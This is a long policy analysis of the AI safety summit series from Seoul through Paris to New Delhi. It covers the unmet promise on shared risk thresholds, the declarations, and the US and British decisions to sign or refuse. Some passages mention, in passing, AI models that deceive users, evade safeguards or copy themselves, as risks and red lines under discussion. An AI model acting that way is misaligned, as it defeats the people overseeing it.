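Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), listed 19 governments, including China, as the main participants in the ministers' sessions. It listed 27 countries and the EU, but not China, as having adopted the statement. Nine of the 27, including Italy, Mexico and Nigeria, are not among the main participants, so a country could evidently endorse the statement without taking a prominent part in the meeting.

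Accounts differ on who signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements" in Seoul. The Asia Business Daily, in *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*, gave the number of countries as 28, possibly because it counted the European Union as a country. The official British and Japanese lists are better evidence, and Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, also reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign.

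Neither government gave a public reason at the time. The UK government said only that China had attended in person and "engaged" in the discussions on safety, and that it hoped China would continue to do so. Beijing may have objected to the practical parts of the text, in which ministers planned to share test data through their safety institutes and write testing guidelines together. China had also stayed out of the Bletchley testing agreement. Human rights language is a weaker explanation, because the Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed, also contained it. A country's absence from the Seoul list does not always mean that it refused to endorse the text. Brazil and Ireland are also missing, though both had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the European Union's endorsement covers Ireland in part.

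Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, told the ministers' session that there was an urgent need for international consensus on "red lines", meaning risks that the world should not accept. He also asked for a testing network that covered every major centre of AI development, and for shared plans for responding if a model came close to a red line. Although Tse was speaking for his own organisation, his speech makes it less likely that the topic of thresholds itself prevented a Chinese endorsement.

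### The promise to work out shared thresholds

A threshold, in this context, is a point fixed in advance beyond which a developer needs additional safeguards. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguish several types:

- A *training compute threshold* is an amount of computing power used to train the model. It is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.
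- A *capability threshold* describes what a model can do, together with the safeguards that would be adequate for it.
- A *risk threshold* sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm.
- A *red line* is a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer adds.

In Seoul, ministers said they planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They would also define the capabilities that could pose such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. The plan does not commit anyone to adopting a threshold or assign the work to a particular body.

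Others described it more boldly. The British press release announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds, "including agreeing when model capabilities could pose 'severe risks'". Landi wrote that the countries would develop an internationally recognised threshold. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* used "red lines" in its headline, although the ministers had written about risks that safeguards might still reduce. The article said that the statement "lacked specificity". The UK government's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024), however, presented its contents as "concrete steps".

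Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, explained how the governments' promise related to the companies'. Companies would set thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". On this account, the governments' threshold would mark the point at which a model needed strong safeguards, and the company would hold the model back if the safeguards could not keep the risk below its own limit. The two would fit together only if a company's limit were not much looser than the governments', which the ministers' statement does not require.

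### What a threshold for biological weapons would need

The ministers gave two examples of severe risk. The first was a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons. To turn this example into a usable rule, governments would have to define "meaningfully", for instance by saying how much help with a biological weapon would count when the user has no laboratory training.

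Governments would first need a measurement, such as a human uplift study. In such a study, researchers give one group of novices access to the model and limit another to ordinary sources, such as the internet. Both groups then attempt harmless tasks that resemble parts of the dangerous work. If 25% of the group with the model succeed and 10% of the other group do, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Governments would then have to decide whether to set the threshold at 5, 15 or 50 points, and for which tasks.

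They could try to derive that level from a risk threshold. Suppose that *N* novices attempt an attack each year, that the model raises each one's chance of success by *u*, and that a successful attack kills *D* people. The additional deaths to expect each year are then

*N* × *u* × *D*.

With 10 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per attack, a government that would accept no more than one additional expected death a year would have to set *u* at 1 in 100,000. Researchers would need about 100,000 novices using the model to expect even one more success than without it, and no study could be that large. Nobody knows *N* or *D* with any confidence either, and a change in either moves the answer in proportion. Governments would therefore probably have to set the capability level by judgement, using tasks on which differences are large enough to see, and the level would be only loosely connected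 to actual deaths.

The next problem is who measures the model. Its developer knows it best but has a commercial reason to find that it falls below the threshold. Most respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues saw conflicts of interest as a difficulty and generally wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds. The ministers recognised a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models developed in their own jurisdictions. For an American model, that would suggest a test by the American institute or by an outside body it trusted. But people can also use the model in Kenya or Germany, so a shared threshold would also require governments to accept one another's results, or at least to see how the testers reached them.

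A model that crossed the threshold for severe risk would not automatically be banned, because the ministers wrote of severe risk "without appropriate mitigations". The developer might train it to refuse dangerous requests, limit some functions to vetted scientists and protect the model from theft. Testers would then try to defeat those safeguards, since the ministers listed resistance to attack among the criteria for judging risk. If the safeguards failed, the developer would have to delay the release or withdraw the model, but the ministers did not say who could order this. Most experts surveyed wanted companies to disclose a breach publicly and tell key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what companies should do after that.

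### From Seoul to the Paris deadline

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, did the most visible work on risk thresholds for advanced AI. Its public consultation ran from 26 July to 10 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds*. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked, among other things, whether computing power was a suitable basis for thresholds and what a developer should have to do once a system exceeds one.

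The expert survey followed in September and October, conducted with researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part, rating their agreement with 98 statements, though not all answered every question. Participants broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that there should be several types of threshold for different purposes. They also agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. They disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold and how many levels to have, and some doubted that thresholds were suitable. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked respondents whether thresholds are appropriate, which may have implied that they are.

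The researchers and the OECD's staff presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group in November (OECD, 2025). On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the OECD and the British institute held a two-hour session on a university campus outside Paris. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* lists the ministers' ambition from Seoul among the initiatives behind it. The two panels included nuclear and aviation specialists and staff from Google DeepMind and Meta. Only two of the nine panellists, Jade Leung of the British institute and Jan Brauner of the EU's AI Office, worked for a party to the Seoul statement.

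The session produced a discussion and a list of open questions. The organisers were still asking which evaluation methods to use for each type of threshold, how to build consensus and "what actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed", all of which the proposals were meant to answer. When Schuett and colleagues published the full survey in August 2025, six months after the deadline, they wrote that it remained unclear which thresholds were appropriate or how to set them. No threshold agreed among the Seoul governments has surfaced since, although the strongest evidence goes only as far as that paper.

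Governments did start to work with companies, academics and civil society, as ministers had said they would in their statement, but this work did not lead to joint proposals by the date the ministers had named. The promise is *weakened* if judged by the statement's modest wording, but it looks much closer to *lapsed* if judged by the British press release, which referred to developing shared thresholds. The EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice also rely on thresholds, but they are the rules of one signatory and cannot substitute for an agreement among 27 countries.

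### Why no agreement followed

Experts at the Paris session mostly gave technical reasons. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares AI with aviation, where the American regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Engineers can work towards that figure because they have long records of flights and failures. Frontier AI is new, keeps changing and has many uses, so there is little past data for estimating its risks. Some participants were not convinced and pointed out that nuclear power was also new when its industry began to discuss thresholds.

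The experts also had trouble converting a limit on risk into a limit on capability, as in the example above. They warned against applying one standard of evidence to every danger, because cybercrime is familiar while the risks of autonomous systems are newer. They accepted that how safe is safe enough depends partly on values, which a precise probability can hide. Two governments with identical test results might still disagree about how many expected deaths to tolerate in exchange for better medicines.

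These difficulties are real, but they cannot be the whole explanation. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had by then published safety frameworks with their own thresholds, and most of the companies' frameworks covered similar dangers, including biological weapons. The governments could therefore have begun with a rough threshold, marked it as provisional and revised it as the tests improved. Instead they left most of the visible work to an organisation to which India, Indonesia, Kenya and several other endorsers of the Seoul statement do not belong.

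RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, offers a political explanation. It argues that people who worked on AI safety, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, underestimated how quickly governments' priorities were shifting towards speeding up AI. France gave its summit a wider economic focus, and by his account the organisers cut risk from the agenda rather than moving it down. Presentations on security threats and on the companies' frameworks took place elsewhere in Paris, often in hotels. The thresholds session fits this explanation only in part. It was an official side event, and the chair of the summit's working group on safety helped to introduce it. But it was held before the leaders arrived, so even good proposals would have had no obvious place in their discussions.

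The political explanation accounts better for the missing governments, and the technical one for the missing numbers. The deadline may also have been unrealistic from the start. The two summits were less than nine months apart. The OECD opened its consultation two months after Seoul, and the expert survey ran until mid-October, which left under four months to turn the answers into proposals.

### Red lines after Seoul

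Scientists have continued to press for limits outside the governments' process. Before the Seoul summit, a group that included Yoshua Bengio met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines, including ones on AI systems that deceive people or replicate on their own. Tse cited the red lines in his speech. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said at the time of the summit that it was "vital" to agree internationally on where AI development would become unacceptably dangerous.

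In July 2025 Chinese and international scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus" at a meeting alongside China's World AI Conference. They again called for red lines, and for research into systems that are safe by design (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*). Some signatories are prominent in both countries' debates, but none could commit a government.

A red line is in one way easier to write than the threshold the ministers had in mind, because nobody has to judge which safeguards are good enough. For instance, governments could forbid a system that copies itself onto other computers without permission. Testers would still have to establish that a model can do this, and a government might have to stop its own national champion. The ministers in Seoul had promised much less, and their proposals did not arrive in time for the Paris summit.

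## The Paris summit of February 2025

Ministers had promised those proposals for the Paris summit, which took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. France named it the AI Action Summit, co-chaired it with India and focused the programme on investment, work, energy and AI in the public interest. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse the closing statement, though their reasons had much less in common than the headlines suggested.

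### Why France changed the subject

According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the "action" in the summit's name meant adopting AI. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract AI investors to France. The organisers brought in more than 1,000 participants, several times the number at Bletchley. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI over the next few years.

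Macron pitched France to investors on its electricity, since data centres need a great deal of it and France has nuclear power plants. Borrowing from Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill", he told the audience that in France investors could "plug, baby, plug". In *Devoid of any meaning*, Davies (2025) compared the event to a tech fair, with corporate side events and a DJ to close the first day.

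Macron was more ambivalent about regulation. He said, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, but he also asked for "smart regulation". When he described a European model of AI, he spoke of protecting intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS noted that he left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, the ideas on which the EU had based its AI Act.

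France also had a national champion in Mistral, which develops large language models. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* noted that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, co-founded the company, and blamed close ties between government and industry for the summit's lack of substance. A government with such a company has an obvious reason to be uneasy about strict rules for model developers. But the evidence that this unease shaped the agenda is circumstantial, and Macron never disowned the EU's rules in Paris.

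Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, also talked mainly about growth. She said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced InvestAI, which would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that more than 60 European companies and investors had pledged. The EU already had its binding law by then, and officials in Brussels worried about whether European companies could catch up with American and Chinese ones.

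For India and many other participants, access to AI mattered more than frontier risk or European competitiveness. The main project for them was a platform for "public interest AI", which would support shared data, computing power, training and technical help. Its nine founders were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Shortly before the summit, Bello (2025), in *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*, expected France to announce a foundation with €2.5 billion over five years to give developing countries open-source tools, but the summit's statement does not mention a budget.

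### The place left for safety

Safety was still on the wider programme, though it was not prominent. Scientists briefed diplomats at Saclay, outside Paris, on 6 and 7 February. A working group on governance had met for seven months beforehand and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's Indian and French chairs, Singh and Verdier, lists safety frameworks among its topics, alongside technical standards and ethics guidelines.

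The organisers moved discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a back room. The report was the finished version of the study that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. According to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's account for RUSI, speakers in the opening session told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. He found the discussion of present harms muted too. Many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul had published them by then, but CSIS reported that none presented its framework at the summit and that they used the stage to show new products instead.

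Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had used the words "science fiction" herself. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that she also saw "no evidence" for catastrophic risks. That claim was too strong, because researchers had already caught models deceiving users in experiments, and the safety report described ways in which general-purpose AI might contribute to catastrophic misuse or a loss of control. A more defensible objection would have been that these findings don't show a catastrophe is likely.

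Some specialists welcomed the omission of existential risk. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that it had always distracted from more urgent dangers, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help, or new kinds of cyberattack, and that safety institutes should keep testing for these. But the summit's statement leaves out biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as existential risk.

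### What the signatories agreed

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* has fewer than 800 words, which makes it much shorter than the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories set six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without excessive market concentration
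- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability for people and the planet
- better coordination of international governance

The signatories attached few actions to this list. Besides the public-interest platform, they welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and called for a network of observatories on jobs. They also confirmed plans already under way at the United Nations for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. A footnote limits the whole text to civilian uses of AI, as at earlier summits.

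The statement has a three-sentence paragraph on safety near the end. In it, the signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", such as disinformation. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement.

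| Subject | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Paris statement (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse in attacks | Concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons, as an example of severe risk | Absent |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Models that deceive people, evade safeguards or copy themselves | Absent |
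| Catastrophic harm | Recognised as possible | Word not used | Absent |
| Risk thresholds | None | Proposals promised before Paris | Absent |
| Testing | A responsibility of developers | Shared test data and joint guidelines | "Audit", as one topic for the public-interest platform |

The signatories did not report on the overdue work on thresholds or set a new date for it. They also did not mention the safety report or the government testing institutes.

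The French had settled on this wording early. Transformer published a draft dated 30 January, and the final text is almost identical except for the number of participating countries. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, said the draft contained nothing "except for platitudes". The French government did not comment on the leak. EU member states had already approved the text by the time leaders arrived, so a major revision would have meant seeking approval from all of them again.

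### Who endorsed the statement

The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. It includes China, India, Brazil, Japan, South Korea and every EU member state. Press counts of 60 or 61 probably come from counting the two unions as countries, or from an error in the French presidency's press copy. That copy, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. It also lists bodies that are not governments, including the OECD, the research institute INRIA and the AI company Hugging Face.

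Of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 endorsed the Paris statement. The other six were the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several countries from the Bletchley process had refused, but only the American and British refusals were publicly explained or prompted much effort to find out why.

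China signed the summit declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom, the two countries with the most experience of testing frontier models, did not. This was awkward for France. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French foreign policy institute Ifri called the two missing signatures "a slap in the face for French diplomacy" and said the Élysée had wanted an alliance of democracies behind the text.

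### The American refusal

JD Vance, the American vice-president, gave his first major speech abroad on the second day of the summit. The Trump administration had taken office three weeks earlier and begun to undo its predecessor's AI policies. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

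US Vice President JD Vance said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that other countries should choose the United States as their partner. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the administration would favour uses of AI that made workers more productive instead of replacing them.

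Much of the speech was about European law. Vance complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, burdened small firms with endless legal costs. He said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. CSIS reported that von der Leyen spoke directly after him and that he did not stay to listen.

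Vance also said that the people who ask most aggressively for safety regulation are very often those who already dominate the market, so governments should check whether a proposed rule would serve the public or the incumbent. This is a fair test of a company's proposals. It is less useful for judging rules that academics and campaigners without products also want, and even a self-interested company can be right about a danger.

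Near the end of his speech, Vance said his argument did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window", but that "focus matters". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities that "threaten all of our people". His security concerns were about hostile states, above all China, which he criticised without naming. He did not discuss accidents or loss of control.

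American business groups and free-market researchers approved of Vance's speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of precautionary, European-style regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

But the speech does not explain the refusal. Vance never mentioned the statement, which imposes no regulations, and his government gave no reason at the time. The best evidence of its reasons is second-hand. CSIS wrote that American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported that the US government had asked for a text that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or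 the United Nations. The final text omits existential risk but mentions the other two. The draft of 30 January had already omitted existential risk, so it is unclear whether American pressure contributed to the omission.

### The British refusal

Keir Starmer's government gave reasons for not signing the statement. A spokesperson said the government "agreed with much" of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and not enough on the "harder questions" that AI raises for national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street also said the statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". Five months later, in answer to a question from the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the original explanation almost word for word.

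Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the British government disagreed with. But the government objected mostly to what the statement left out, and both of its criticisms were accurate. The word "security" does not appear in the text, and "secure" appears only in two lists of adjectives. On governance, the signatories endorse a long list of existing bodies and processes without deciding what each should do.

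It is less clear what Britain did about them beforehand. Starmer's spokesman said the government had worked with the French throughout, according to Alliance News, yet the text hardly changed after 30 January. Either Britain didn't press for language on national security or France declined to add it. Neither government has published the exchange.

Britain did sign two other texts in Paris, on sustainable AI and on cybersecurity. UKAI, a British trade body that questioned how the industry could reconcile environmental responsibility with its growing need for energy, welcomed the refusal partly for that reason. The same concern is unlikely to have motivated the government, which joined a coalition for sustainable AI on the same day.

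### Whether the two countries had rejected safety

The summit statement said almost nothing about frontier safety, so the refusals to sign it were weak evidence of a retreat on that issue. France, China and the EU signed it without accepting any duty to test a model or limit a risk. Many observers nevertheless saw the refusals as a joint retreat by the two governments that had founded the first safety institutes. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said that Britain risked its "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI.

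Vance's speech is better evidence of the American position than the missing US signature. He told an international audience that safety was no longer the priority, and nothing in his government's reported objections suggests that a stronger safety section would have won him over. Britain, by contrast, wanted more on security. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary published by RUSI, suggested that Britain's refusal to sign might show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley.

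Britain's refusal to sign the summit declaration is probably better evidence of a shift towards national security than of a defence or a rejection of AI safety as a whole. Downing Street objected to the declaration's treatment of "security", a narrower subject than delegates had discussed at Bletchley. It also complained about "opportunity", which hardly suggests a wish for tighter controls. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

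The other common explanation is that Britain was following the United States. A Downing Street spokesman denied this, saying "This isn't about the US." Asked directly, Starmer's spokesperson claimed to be "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. That claim is hard to take at face value, because Alliance News referred to earlier reports that Britain would not sign after the Americans had raised concerns about the wording.

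Britain had practical reasons to stay close to Washington. Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect British exports, and the BBC described a government trying to keep good relations with him while also moving closer to the EU. When the draft leaked, Bradley argued that signing would not be in the new American administration's interests and that, if the United States stayed out, Britain "should strongly consider also declining to sign".

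The two explanations are compatible. Britain seems to have been genuinely dissatisfied with the text, but governments often sign vague declarations they find unsatisfactory, especially when a close partner is the host. An American refusal would have made it easier for Britain to refuse and harder for it to sign. Neither government has made enough public to show whether Britain would have refused alone.

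### The criticism and the hosts' defence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by the company. He predicted that AI systems might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to address how democracies could stay ahead of authoritarian states, the security risks of AI, and its effects on jobs and the economy.

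Amodei and Vance both wanted to control the supply of advanced chips, but they disagreed about domestic oversight. Amodei asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities, with outside evaluators involved. As the head of a leading company who favoured regulation, he was also the kind of petitioner Vance had warned about.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology and does not sell AI models, was harsher. According to CSIS, it urged countries not to sign because it found the text extremely vague and unambitious. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Davies that the statement did not address security threats and that "this weakness led countries not to sign". His explanation is consistent with what Britain said, but not with the reported American objections, which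 were to things the text included.

Critics who worried about present harms were also disappointed. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told Davies that the statement did not adequately address real-world harms or unequal access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique said that words such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" mean little unless governments agree on their definitions, but she was more hopeful about the energy observatory. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, also credited the summit with bringing AI's own sustainability into international politics. Paris's clearest addition to the series was the energy debate, which was reportedly among the subjects that Washington wanted left out.

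The hosts defended the summit mainly by pointing to its purpose. Von der Leyen said that it was "focused on action, and that is exactly what we need right now". Macron argued for international cooperation and rules as conditions for AI to advance. Singh and Verdier presented the working group's seven months of talks as a search for points of consensus across all of AI governance, with safety as one field among several. These are reasonable answers to the charge that the agenda was too broad, but they do not explain why the signatories dropped the thresholds. The hosts could have kept the thresholds in a single sentence without giving up any of their own priorities.

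Some European officials told CSIS that, given the lack of tangible results, they were considering asking for the summits to end and for the work to move to the United Nations and other existing bodies. The Élysée had already announced that India would host the next summit.

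## The New Delhi summit of February 2026 and the plans for Geneva

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, took the series further in the direction France had chosen when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. The summit lasted five days, and Fortune noted that it was the first of the series in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its declaration contains even less about dangerous AI than the Paris statement. The United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

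### What India wanted as host

India wanted governments to discuss who gets to use AI and who profits from it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology, said that the promises companies made at the summit put India "at the forefront of building a Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to PTI's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described the event as a showcase for a country that hopes to be a counterweight to the United States and China.

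Access to computing power explains much of this. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That leaves about 10% for all other countries, including India.

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes an Indian approach centred on public services and on systems that work across the country's 22 languages, rather than on a wholly independent "stack" of chips, data centres, models and applications. Many panellists accepted that the scale needed to develop foundation models is a barrier, and preferred to focus on particular national needs.

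Other governments seem to share these priorities. Before the UN held its own meeting on AI governance in July 2026, it collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An agenda about skills, infrastructure and access was therefore closer to what most governments wanted than the British agenda of 2023 had been. A host who wants many signatures has good reason to start with such an agenda, even if the British were right about the risks.

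### The seven pillars and what remains of frontier safety

The declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called "chakras". The signatories take note of, or "recognize", at least one voluntary initiative under each pillar. The full text is on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

| Pillar | Initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources, support for local innovation |
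| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Copying and scaling up successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons | Shared tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pooling research capacity across regions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform still in development | Exchanging knowledge about adopting AI |
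| Human capital | Guiding principles for reskilling, workforce playbook | Preparing workers and officials |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles, infrastructure playbook | Affordable and energy-efficient systems |

If any part of the declaration addresses frontier safety, it is the third pillar. The signatories note there that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, of "industry-led voluntary measures", and of policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm" or "frontier". It also does not name the earlier summits, so the signatories did not even mention the Seoul commitments, which they had "noted" in Paris.

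The Trusted AI Commons could still be useful. A government with no testing team of its own might use a benchmark from it, and contributors are free to add tests for dangerous capabilities. But contributing is voluntary, and countries that endorsed the declaration have no duty to run a test or act on a bad result.

Access was India's main concern, but the access pillar is just as weak. The Charter is a "voluntary and non-binding framework" that operates "while respecting national laws", which would include any law restricting chip exports. No government promised computing power, money or models to another.

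### How many governments endorsed it

By 21 February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, gave a total of 88 the same day, so the "86" and the "88" in press reports are the same count. The embassy lists 89 endorsers (87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency), and Vikaspedia gives 91. Neither total is dated, and late endorsements would explain why they are higher.

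The embassy's list includes 26 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. Of the six Bletchley countries that did not endorse the Paris statement, only Türkiye is also missing from this list. Twelve African countries are on the list, compared with three at Bletchley, which is some evidence that India broadened the summit series. The United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Cuba are also on it, and a text that all six can accept is unlikely to contain demanding commitments.

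### Why the United States and Britain signed this time

Neither government seems to have explained its endorsement in public, so the best evidence of their reasons is the wording. The New Delhi text leaves out most of what American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris. It doesn't mention the UN or use the words "inclusive", "diversity" or "environment", and it treats energy as a matter of efficiency and cost. The signatories call for "further international cooperation", but in the same paragraph they promise to respect national sovereignty.

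The declaration also omits the word "governance". It contains no rules, so the US administration, which had objected to global rules for AI, could sign it without contradicting itself. It is unknown whether Washington asked for any of these omissions. The draft was almost final eight days before the meeting, so any American pressure on the wording would have had to come before then.

Britain's support for the New Delhi text is harder to explain. Keir Starmer's government had found the Paris statement too vague on governance and said it did too little to address national security, and both complaints apply at least as well to the New Delhi text. British officials could point out that security now had its own pillar, but that pillar is about making AI systems secure and trustworthy, and it leaves out terrorism, cyberattacks and hostile states.

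If those were Britain's real reasons in Paris, it should have refused again or explained what had changed. Its decision to sign in New Delhi makes it more likely that the American position influenced it in 2025, since the clearest difference a year later was that the United States also signed. But Starmer's government may instead have decided that refusing had gained it little, or that a harmless text was not worth offending India over.

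### What Michael Kratsios said about global governance

The American delegation was senior but did not include the president or vice-president. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led it. Under secretaries from the State and Commerce departments and Ambassador Sergio Gor accompanied him, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). China did not send its head of state either. *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* noted that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year.

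Kratsios spoke on Friday 20 February, before the organisers released the declaration (AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026)). "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the delegates, adding that his government had said this many times. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that governance has to be local because it must serve the needs of particular people. He also said that rules protecting the public are necessary to earn people's trust, and he favoured national rules for particular sectors and uses.

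He doubted that the summits' changes of name, from "safety" to "action" to "impact", were "much more than cosmetic". He thought too many international forums still kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and gave the example of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session was still five months away.

Kratsios never mentioned the declaration. His speech and the American endorsement are compatible on the main point, since the signatories created no global authority. The endorsement is harder to reconcile with his statement to governments that putting their own people first does not mean joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic". A list of voluntary initiatives that the signatories mostly "take note of" comes close to that description. The most likely explanation is that signing required nothing of the United States and pleased a host to which it wanted to sell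 technology.

Much of the speech was a sales pitch for American AI. Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available technology for one's own people, and called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country. He offered American systems that buyers could control themselves while keeping their data within their borders. To help them pay, he announced new AI programmes at several US financing agencies and a new World Bank fund. A "Tech Prosperity Corps" within the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers. He also announced an initiative on standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which was the closest he came to a safety measure.

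This was a more concrete answer to India's demand for access than anything in the declaration, but the seller can change its mind. By July 2026, many of the countries in an American-led supply-chain partnership wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, because Washington had delayed the release of one, Anthropic's Fable 5. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also said that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or afford.

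Kratsios also claimed, without giving an example, that policies focused on safety and "speculative risks" shut developing countries out of the AI economy. The shortages he listed for poorer countries were of money and technical skill, which safety rules don't cause, though heavy compliance costs could keep small firms out of a market.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

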